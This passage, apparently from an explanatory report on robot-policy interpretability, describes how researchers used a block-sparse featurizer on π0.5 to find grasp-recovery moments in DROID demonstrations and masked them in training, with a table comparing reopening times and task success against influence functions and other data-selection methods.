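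To check for harm, the researchers tested a milder version of the filter, built only from successes, on 18 MetaWorld tasks that π0.5 already performed well. They reported the best of six settings for each task, and no success rate fell. This shows that each task has a harmless setting, but it doesn't show that the filter that repairs one task is safe for the others.

Changing the data can be a cleaner test, because the robot then runs without any artificial edit, but the change has to be suitable. When Miao and colleagues instead fine-tuned π0.5 on the same 15 rollouts per task, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 43% to 40%, probably because the model overfit to so few examples. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the data were not at fault.

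The featurizer study changed the data more selectively. A block-sparse featurizer is like a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature covers a small group of directions (three in most of these experiments) instead of one. In π0.5, the experimenters found a feature that was active in 56 of 81 time steps during recoveries from failed grasps and in none of 25 time steps during successful grasps. They used it to search the DROID demonstrations and found recoveries in 6.5% of episodes. They then trained π0.5 again with the loss switched off for action chunks that overlapped these recoveries, which removed 1.38% of the action tokens from training.

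To test recovery, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. They compared their data selection method with others that chose about the same amount of data, including influence functions. The table gives the average reopening time over 15 recovery trials per method and success rates from 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials.

| Data masked | Time to reopen the gripper | Task success |
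|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random moments | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Most similar activations | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Difference between average activations | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Highest influence | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Moments with the recovery feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

The paper's text gives different times, 1.89 and 14.25 seconds, for a smaller set of trials, but the effect is large in both sets. Since random masking had much less effect, the robot evidently learned to reopen its gripper from the selected moments. Ordinary performance did not get worse, at least on one pick-and-place task.

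The experiment removed a behavior that the developer would want to keep, which is the opposite of a repair. It also tests the data rather than the feature, because the experimenters used the feature to find the right demonstrations but did not edit it while the robot was recovering. The feature might only register that a grasp has failed, without causing the recovery.

An engineer could use the same procedure to remove an unwanted habit that comes from particular demonstrations. It would not help much with the soup, because almost every demonstration supports its remembered position. Adding demonstrations with the soup in other places is more promising. The engineer could then test the arm with ketchup and milk as well.
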